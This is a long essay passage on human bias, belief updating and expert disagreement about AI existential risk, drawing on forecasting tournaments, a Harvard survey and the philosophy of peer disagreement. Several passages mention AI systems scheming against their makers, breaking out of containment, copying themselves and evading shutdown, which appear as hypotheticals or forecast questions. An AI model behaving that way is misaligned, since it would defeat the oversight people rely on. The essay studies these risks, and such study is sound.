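Herd argues that even modest biases matter, because a complicated belief passes through several stages of thought and each stage starts from the results of the one before. A reader picks articles that support their view, judges them leniently and then remembers them better. Herd expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds of the favoured belief, and includes a second set of biases that come from the people one trusts. The table gives his figures for a scientist who takes care to read both sides, and for the average participant in a psychology experiment.

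| Stage | Careful scientist | Average participant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Experiments, for the 1.9 |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Experiments |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Experiments with mixed results |
| Others' influence on framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Others' influence on selection | 1.1 | 2 | Guess |
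| Others' influence on judgement | 1.12 | 1.12 | Guess informed by a few studies |
| Others' influence on memory | 1.1 | 1.1 | Guess |
| **All stages multiplied** | **2.86** | **9.01** | |

Herd then reduces the totals to 2.30 and 6.60, because biases sometimes offset each other. If the evidence justified a credence of 50%, the careful scientist would hold one of about 70% and the average participant one of about 87%. Even someone who worked hard to correct every bias would reach 58%.

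He calls these very rough estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. Much of the total comes from his guesses about stages that experimenters have not studied. With only the three stages they have studied, the average participant's factor is 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1, or 2.34, which turns 50% into 70%.

The measured figures also have problems. A person who rates an argument 12% higher has not necessarily multiplied the odds by 1.12, since a rating is not a likelihood ratio. The effect of one-sided reading also depends on how much someone reads. Suppose that each article, taken at face value, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the side it supports. Someone who reads four articles that support her view and two that oppose it would multiply the odds on her view by 1.5², or 2.25. If she reads forty and twenty, the factor is 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000. In practice the articles repeat one another,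 and a sensible reader allows for having picked them, so the real distortion could be well above or below Herd's 1.9.

Herd may also be counting one bias twice. The students in Taber and Lodge's experiment chose arguments by the name of the organisation, so they decided what to read and whom to trust in the same choice, but Herd gives each decision a separate factor. No one has measured the combined effect of all the stages on a belief formed over years. His general claim that small biases in the same direction add up to a larger one is much more likely to be right than his numbers.

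The stage with the least evidence may matter most for AI risk. Herd compares two well-known estimates. Joe Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe, including that the AI has the wrong goals, nobody corrects them and it seeks power. He multiplied his probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised this to 10%. Nate Soares lists three things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe: the state of the world, the technical work and the conduct of the organisations building the AI. He puts the chance of disaster above 90%.

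Someone mildly pessimistic about each item could conclude that catastrophe is unlikely or very likely, depending on which list they used. If each of Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe has a 60% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 5%. If each of Soares's three conditions for avoiding catastrophe has a 40% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Herd can reconcile the two frameworks, but says it takes work. Carlsmith and Soares need not be biased, since both give detailed reasons for their numbers. A newcomer who sees only one of the lists is at greater risk of bias.

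### When two people should move apart

Resistance to evidence can also be rational. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that in many experiments on motivated reasoning, an unbiased person with different starting beliefs would have given the same answers as the supposedly biased one. Experimenters can infer from political party what the participants want to be true, but also what they already believe.

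People can reasonably spend longer looking for faults in an unwelcome study. Suppose researchers report that an AI system schemed against its makers, based on a kind of experiment that detects scheming 90% of the time when it is there and reports it 5% of the time when it isn't. A reader who gave scheming a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 15%, while a reader who began at 50% should move to about 95%. The first reader has a much better reason to check the method, because for her there is still about an 85% chance that the report is wrong.

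A few experiments do separate motive from belief. In one by Celniker and Ditto (2024), which Herd describes, people rated a study's methods lower when its results went against their politics than when they did not know the results. The researchers measured prior beliefs separately and found that preferences still had an effect of their own. In an older experiment by Dawson and colleagues, people had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 15% looked properly for cards that could refute it, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they themselves might die early. This experiment separates motive from belief less cleanly, because people may have had good grounds to doubt that they would die early.

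Both readers in the scheming example moved in the same direction, but two people can move in opposite directions if they trust the source differently. In September 2026 Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called AI companies' talk of a slowdown "the biggest grift" she had seen. According to *AI Safety Debate Intensifies* (Chicago's Morning Answer, 2026), she thinks that the technology does not do what the companies claim and that they want government money.

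Suppose three people each give 20% to the claim that AI will soon be dangerous, and then hear a company's chief executive say that it will. The first thinks executives would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, so he moves to 50%. The second thinks they would say it 80% of the time either way, because it attracts attention, so she stays at 20%. The third thinks a company with a dangerous product would be more likely to keep quiet, for fear of lawsuits. He estimates that executives would say it 60% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, a ratio of 0.75, so he falls to 16%. All three have reasoned correctly from what they believe about executives. They could make more progress by discussing those beliefs than by hearing more executives' statements.

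People can also react differently to the same evidence because they doubted different things. Ana and Ben, two sceptics, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 4%. Ana thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will ever outdo human researchers, but that a catastrophe would be 80% likely if it did. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will outdo human researchers, but only a 5% chance of a catastrophe if it does, because he expects people to keep control. For simplicity, neither sees any risk from weaker systems. An AI then proves a famous theorem, as happened in 2026, and both agree that this is ten times as likely if AI is going to outdo human researchers as if it isn't.

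| | Ana, before | Ana, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes researchers | 5% | 34% | 80% | 98% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe** | **4%** | **28%** | **4%** | **5%** |

Ana and Ben agreed about the risk beforehand and agree about the evidence, yet Ana's estimate is now almost six times Ben's. Ben needs to see evidence about whether people can control AI before he changes his estimate, and a theorem is not that kind of evidence. Ana may mistake his unwillingness to change it for denial. Some of the panellists whose ratings hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 may have been in Ben's position.

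Some public sceptics sound like Ben. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real, but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. The computer scientists in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026) call fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated. Both claims are about the near future, so a person could agree with them and still give extinction by 2100 a probability of 10%.

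### Moving thresholds

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had long been sceptical that AI would take over the world in his lifetime, thinks many of his colleagues have no such excuse. He wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) a week after news that AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. In it, he recalls that sceptics like him used to say, around 2006, that a machine would not take over the world without warning. There would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, working together to hack websites and solving Millennium Prize Problems, and that would be the time to panic.

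Aaronson believes the signs have now arrived. He complains about people who respond to each sign by saying that nobody ever doubted it, although they had doubted it themselves, and then name a new feat that would really change their minds. He writes that he was wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, was right.

Aaronson named a threshold in advance for changing his mind, and he kept to it. But the threshold had two parts. Sceptics in 2006 said that the feats would be alarming, and also that a takeover would not come without warning. The second prediction has held up fairly well, since the warnings have come one after another over about a decade. Someone who was relying on having time to react could fairly point to this record. Solving equations is also evidence of ability, which would change Ana's view a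 lot and Ben's hardly at all.

People can also have a good reason to change a threshold. Someone may have thought that only a machine with human-like understanding could prove a hard theorem, and then learn from the proof that another method works. Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？* that the mathematical results of that summer were less novel than they looked, and that the hacking incidents were due to poor security. If they are right, the sceptics' conditions had not been met. But someone who keeps making that defence against each new result without looking into it is playing the game Aaronson describes.

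People worried about AI risk can move thresholds too, for instance by predicting superintelligence in a certain year and then naming a later one when that year passes without it. A later date is fine if the forecaster also becomes less confident in the method that produced the first.

The mathematician Ken Ono had less room to move his threshold, because he had picked the test problems himself. A sceptic who reads about somebody else's theorem can wonder how much help the machine had. YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* recounts that the research company Epoch AI recruited Ono to write problems that AI models would get wrong. He struggled to do it, and the experience shook him.

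Some people have become less worried, and their accounts are just as mixed. One mathematician and computer scientist had thought of working on AI safety, then noticed how attractive the idea was. The mathematician already had money, fun and respect from mathematics, and saving the world would add cosmic significance. The mathematician also realised that calling a car "self-driving" rather than "pre-driven" made it easy to imagine the car having intentions, and became much more sceptical.

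These are good reasons to distrust one's own earlier confidence, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. The mathematician then suggested, in a rough draft, that the chance that safety work is effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Reaching that figure from even odds would take fifty independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the work is useless as if it is effective. The mathematician seems to have overcome one bias and then become over-confident in the other direction.

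Another person who became less worried gave reasons about AI itself. He had come to think that human values are easier to learn than he had thought, because the genome has little room to specify them in detail. He also thought that companies will pay to control AI because uncontrolled AI is bad for business. Either claim may be wrong, but other people can examine them without knowing his motives.

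### Telling a reason from an excuse

To an observer, Ben looks the same as someone who just doesn't want to be alarmed. Taber and Lodge doubt that research can establish exactly where rational scepticism ends and bias begins. They would draw the line where scepticism becomes unreasonably hard to change, and especially where it leads people to avoid information.

It helps to know when a person first gave their reason for dismissing new evidence. If Ben was already saying in 2020 that AI would become very capable and that people would control it, the theorem is irrelevant to his view. If he used to say that machines could never be creative, and only after the proof began saying that people would control AI, he has probably looked for a new reason to keep his old conclusion.

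One way to test whether a sceptic is right to dismiss an AI success is to ask what she made of AI's earlier failures. Suppose she gives 10% to some claim about dangerous AI, and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will solve a great problem within ten years. If a solution would raise her to 30%, then ten years without one must lower her to 5%, because the two results have to average out to her present view (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). If she took comfort from each year in which AI fell short, she can't then treat its success as irrelevant. The same applies to a worried person who is alarmed when a model misbehaves in a test, and equally alarmed when it behaves well because it might be hiding something. If one result makes him more worried, the other has to make him less worried, at least slightly.

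People with real reasons for a view can usually give up part of their case without giving up all of it. Marcus was answering Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus rejected the forecast, but he defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted that Coxon was in a position to know what people inside those companies think. Someone who only wanted to dismiss the warning could have used the false stories to discredit him.

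Celniker and Ditto's experiment suggests a check that people could try on themselves. Before reading the results of a study of scheming by AI models, a sceptic and a worried colleague could each write down whether the method is sound. If the sceptic approves of the method but finds a fatal flaw after learning that the models schemed, the flaw may be real, but she should ask why she did not see it before she knew the results. Her colleague should ask himself the same question if he finds the flaw only after learning that the models did not scheme.

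## Does hearing the other side change minds?

People who distrust their own judgement can listen to those who disagree with them. Several groups have tried this on AI risk and recorded the results. People who already knew the subject hardly changed their estimates after weeks of argument, while many newcomers changed theirs in about an hour, mostly towards the view of the speaker they had come to hear.

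### Four months of argument

The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted participants to persuade one another, and paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates at the end of the tournament.

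| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, which is easier when they can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they point to the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and who overestimated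 how worried everyone else was.

The second clue is stronger, since people who overestimate how many others share their fears have probably spent a lot of time with others who do. The first is weaker because someone who thinks the danger will begin only when AI surpasses people, some time after 2030, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both clues concern only the worried participants, but the superforecasters changed their minds just as little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that have resolved, so their records do not show which group should have moved toward the other.

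Hadshar also reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, a result sceptics might use. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, who were only five people. But superforecasters did better than experts at this task mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and predicting each other's views is a different skill from predicting what will happen in 2100.

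Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organisers had tried to encourage persuasion on too many questions, 59 in all. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also admitted that after so much time on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could see recent AI progress as hype, and he was not ready to argue with them.

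McCluskey did have one success, with another participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts he never got round to describing.

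In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said that no conversation in a comment thread had ever changed his mind, and that he had wanted to set up calls. A reader added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So many of the experts the superforecasters were supposed to learn from had left before the end.

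A better discussion of the pace of AI might not have helped much, though, because most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

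### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

If the format was to blame, a better one should have brought the two sides closer. The institute tried one in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

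Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators steered most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when discussion turned hostile. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The sceptics had much more exposure to the case for worry than the concerned participants had to the case against it.

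Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so they did not move in any clear direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised his only to correct a typing error.

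On the concerned side, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were beginning to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Only one of the six gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Judging by the participants' own explanations, the discussions contributed very little, but nobody can say exactly how much without a comparison group that followed the news and did not talk to the other side.

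The size of the change depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. In odds, the median concerned participant started at 333 times the median sceptic's figure and ended at 208 times, after two months of reading and argument. To reach the concerned view, the median sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to the first figure at the start and the second at the end.

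Misunderstanding alone does not explain the disagreement between the two sides. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their accounts of the opposing case mostly matched what its supporters had written. The concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted arguments not backed by real cases. One sceptic, writing from his opponents' point of view, even complained of his own side's "smug dismissiveness".

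However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first point on the concerned side's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. The concerned participants did report the sceptics' view that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out. The same two framings divide Soares and Carlsmith, so the sceptics may have missed one of the main sources of the disagreement.

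### Looking for the question that would settle it

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, which in this study were events whose outcome would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. They collected about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows each group's median probability for some of these events, and its median probability of catastrophe if each one happens.

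| Event by 2030 | Concerned: event | Concerned: catastrophe if so | Sceptics: event | Sceptics: catastrophe if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
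| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question about METR was one of the best at bringing the sides together. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If it had found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned participants would be slightly reassured, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, by an expected 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Two popular topics, whether the American economy grows by 4% a year and whether the government requires AI systems to pass tests before release, made no difference to the median person on either side.

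No single question could have done much, because the sceptics' estimates were so low. A person's possible future estimates have to average out to her present one, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1%. She would contradict herself if she expected to be persuaded. An opponent who hopes to move her will usually be disappointed, though her starting estimate may still be wrong.

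For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to superforecasters, but the median sceptic would not respond at all if alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned participants would respond strongly to alignment researchers and a little to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because trusted people who change their minds have probably seen new evidence. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can keep its view after the evidence has changed. The sceptics would also follow their peers only part of the way. If the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median sceptic would be at 1%.

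The row on mathematics shows that in 2023 the sceptics thought it twice as likely as the concerned participants did that AI would solve novel problems by 2030. Neither group expected this to change the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median estimate of that risk was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and nearly 24% if it did not, so they expected to be slightly less worried. A sceptic from this study who is barely more worried after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore reacting as the sceptics predicted in 2023, not making an excuse after the event. But participants spent only about ten minutes on each forecast of this kind, and might have answered differently if they had pictured a result that famous.

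### Where the two sides agreed

The groups were much closer on questions about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included human extinction, the loss of half the population, and people rating their well-being below 4 out of 10.

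The two groups agreed partly because the thousand-year question counted outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics therefore expected AI to outdo people at nearly all mental work this century and then remain under human direction for hundreds of years. The institute says it still cannot explain this long delay.

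The disagreement about this century went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. Some sceptics regarded 1% as alarmingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

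Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are mostly beliefs about causes, which Koçak and colleagues also found to underlie many disputes between podcast guests.

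Rosenberg and colleagues think these expectations reflect two general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also had more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

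Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about that last difference. One wondered whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only about AI, which would suggest they were making an exception for an idea they liked. Another replied that their reliance on long arguments could come from the position they were defending, since anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why in several steps, rather than simply pointing to the past. The first reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that the argument for AI risk is weakened by its failure to persuade a group chosen for good forecasting.

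The answer is somewhat persuasive, but the superforecasters' good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within two years, where it is usually right to assume that the world changes slowly. The same assumption would make them slow to recognise an exception, and they did underestimate AI's progress on the tournament's benchmarks.

### An hour at Harvard

People new to the debate change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions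 for another 13 minutes.

Soares and Kestin also ran the survey and wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

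| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if people were learning, since someone new to an argument has more to gain from hearing it than someone who has known it for years. Experts also hardly changed their views after reading the short passages in Field's survey.

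Only two of the ten self-described experts at Harvard changed their answers, so the downward movement could easily be chance. The evidence that they were hard to persuade is slightly better. If each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

Attendees reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by several arguments might have realised how little she knew and ticked "a little", while someone who had heard nothing surprising might have ticked "a great deal". This would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Newcomers had also arrived about as worried as everyone else, unlike those in Field's survey, perhaps because people who find the idea silly are unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title.

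Kestin and Soares report that the data favour a real upward shift over no shift by 3,734 to 1. This ratio is based on the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 upward and six downward. It is strong evidence that the audience's answers shifted, but not that AI is dangerous.

Suppose a listener in the audience goes from 50% to 70% confident that Soares is right. That change is justified if she was 2.33 times as likely to hear such a convincing case if he is right as if he is wrong. But he has made this case many times, and a practised speaker can be convincing about something false. If she would find him convincing 95% of the time if he is right and 80% of the time if he is wrong, the likelihood ratio is only 1.19, and she should stop at 54%. She could justify a bigger change if she followed the argument and checked its steps herself, but an hour leaves little time for that.

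The audience also became more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 of a point, among those who had known only a little. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But people persuaded by a speaker's skill rather than the arguments would show the same pattern.

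An hour like this gives a newcomer good reason to feel that she understands the question better, but much less reason to feel sure of her answer. She has heard an advocate reply to objections that someone else chose, but has not heard an equally capable sceptic make the opposite case. If one hour raised her estimate by 12 points, another hour might move it back. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

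### A search for disagreement that failed

In July 2025, some of the best-known rivals in the debate spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped to write *AI 2027*, met with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft of the resulting essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

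They agreed that AI systems might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as its makers intend, and that AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. None of them expected "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, before 2029. They wrote that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

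A year later, the prediction about science looks far too cautious. In 2026 AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction could still hold if read narrowly, because a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis and some people would not call mathematics a science. The date it refers to is also more than two years away. But the two camps' apparent agreement would have badly misled a reader in November 2025 who took it as evidence that AI would contribute little to major discoveries before 2029.

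Both sides were looking at the same AI systems and could fail to foresee the same advance, so they could be wrong even where they agree. Their agreement is still some evidence, because opponents are unlikely to have copied a claim from each other.

The agreement was also weaker than it looked. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote that they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. If one forecaster gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2%, both would agree that it probably won't. But they disagree a great deal about the near future, since its arrival would favour the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 20. A search for strongly held disagreements can miss this, because someone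 at 40% does not hold either answer strongly.

Joint writing probably hid more differences of this kind. Several of the shared predictions are only that something is "possible" or that nobody would be very surprised by it, and people can agree to that with very different probabilities in mind. A reader commenting on Asterisk's page asked which observations in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay does not answer this, although its authors were working together on measurements that might.

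### When a change of mind is worth having

Argument can change firmly held beliefs on other subjects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when they thought they were talking to a human. Structured discussion has also made teams of human experts more accurate forecasters, according to *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025). In both cases people can check the new belief against facts or outcomes, which they can't do when they move from 50% to 70% on the probability of extinction from AI.

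People can also change their answers a great deal without learning anything about AI. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Compared with that, a sceptic's move from 0.10% to 0.12% is tiny. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

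Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% when he read the tournament's results. He moved further than the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, who had spent 31 hours on it. He changed his estimate because so many capable people disagreed with him, not because of the sceptics' arguments, which hadn't impressed him and if anything made him want to move less. He said he couldn't bring himself to go any lower.

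Someone can also learn from an opponent without changing her estimate. Before the collaboration, a concerned participant might have tried to persuade sceptics by talking about economic growth or progress in mathematics. Afterwards she would know that most sceptics don't think these matter, and that a demonstration of an AI evading shutdown would move them much more. Comparing her estimates from before and after would not show that she had learned which evidence to look for.

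The Harvard study could be extended to separate learning from persuasion. Half of a new audience could hear Soares first and an equally skilled sceptic a week later, while the other half heard them in the opposite order. If people were weighing the arguments, the two halves should end up with similar estimates. If each half ended up closer to the view of the speaker it heard last, the estimates would mostly reflect the order of the talks. Asking everyone again after three months would show how much of either effect had lasted.

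## What should you believe when equally informed people disagree?

Philosophers disagree about whether Scott Alexander was right to lower his estimate just because so many capable people disagreed with him. Some think you should move a long way towards the view of an "epistemic peer", someone as able and well informed as you are. Others think the original evidence still counts, so someone who has read it correctly can move less.

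### The restaurant bill

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine, and both feel as sure as they usually do. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. The philosopher Adam Elga also defends this position, called the equal weight view, which gives a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Philosophers call a view conciliatory if it requires a large move towards a peer's opinion, and steadfast if it lets people mostly keep their own.

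One argument for equal weight is about track records. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% sure you were right whenever you and a peer disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

Christensen uses a case of two doctors to challenge the view that both people might be reasonable and neither needs to change their mind. The doctors have examined the same patient and read the same research, but one gives 65% to diagnosis A and 35% to diagnosis B, and the other gives the reverse. The treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports her colleague's figures just as well as her own, she can hardly put the patient through that pain because she happened to arrive at 65%. She should either think that her colleague has misjudged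 the evidence or move her estimate towards his.

You do not have to give equal weight to every clever person who disagrees with you. If the friend at dinner had said that each person owed $430, more than the whole bill, you could reasonably trust your own answer, because someone who gives an absurd figure has usually made a mistake. More generally, a person is your peer on a question only if, setting aside your own reasoning about it, you would expect them to do as well as you.

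This condition is hard to apply to AI risk. A worried researcher may think that a sceptic is wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether it will seek power and how governments will respond. If she leaves aside only her reasoning about extinction, she still has those other reasons to doubt his judgement, so she does not regard him as a peer, and he can reason the same way about her. The equal weight view therefore lets both of them keep their opinions almost unchanged. This answers the complaint that the view would make everyone give up every controversial opinion, but it also means that the people who disagree most thoroughly have the least reason to listen to each other.

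### Does the evidence still count?

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts equal weight for simple cases, such as two people at a finish line who saw different horses win, but rejects it as a general rule. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. Equal weight moves both to 50%, a figure based only on their two opinions and not on the evidence itself. Kelly thinks the person who made the mistake should move further.

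He finds the equal-weight view even stranger when both peers are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other says 90%. On that view, 80% becomes the reasonable credence for both once they compare answers, even though each was over-confident alone. This could happen with two researchers worried about AI risk or two professors sceptical of it.

But Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take other people's disagreement into account. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another. Each examines it independently and says that it is unsound. The mathematician would be unreasonable to stay practically certain of the proof, even though it is valid, because people often make mistakes that they can't see. On Kelly's total evidence view, a person's credence should reflect both the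 original evidence and what other people's reactions suggest about it. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence.

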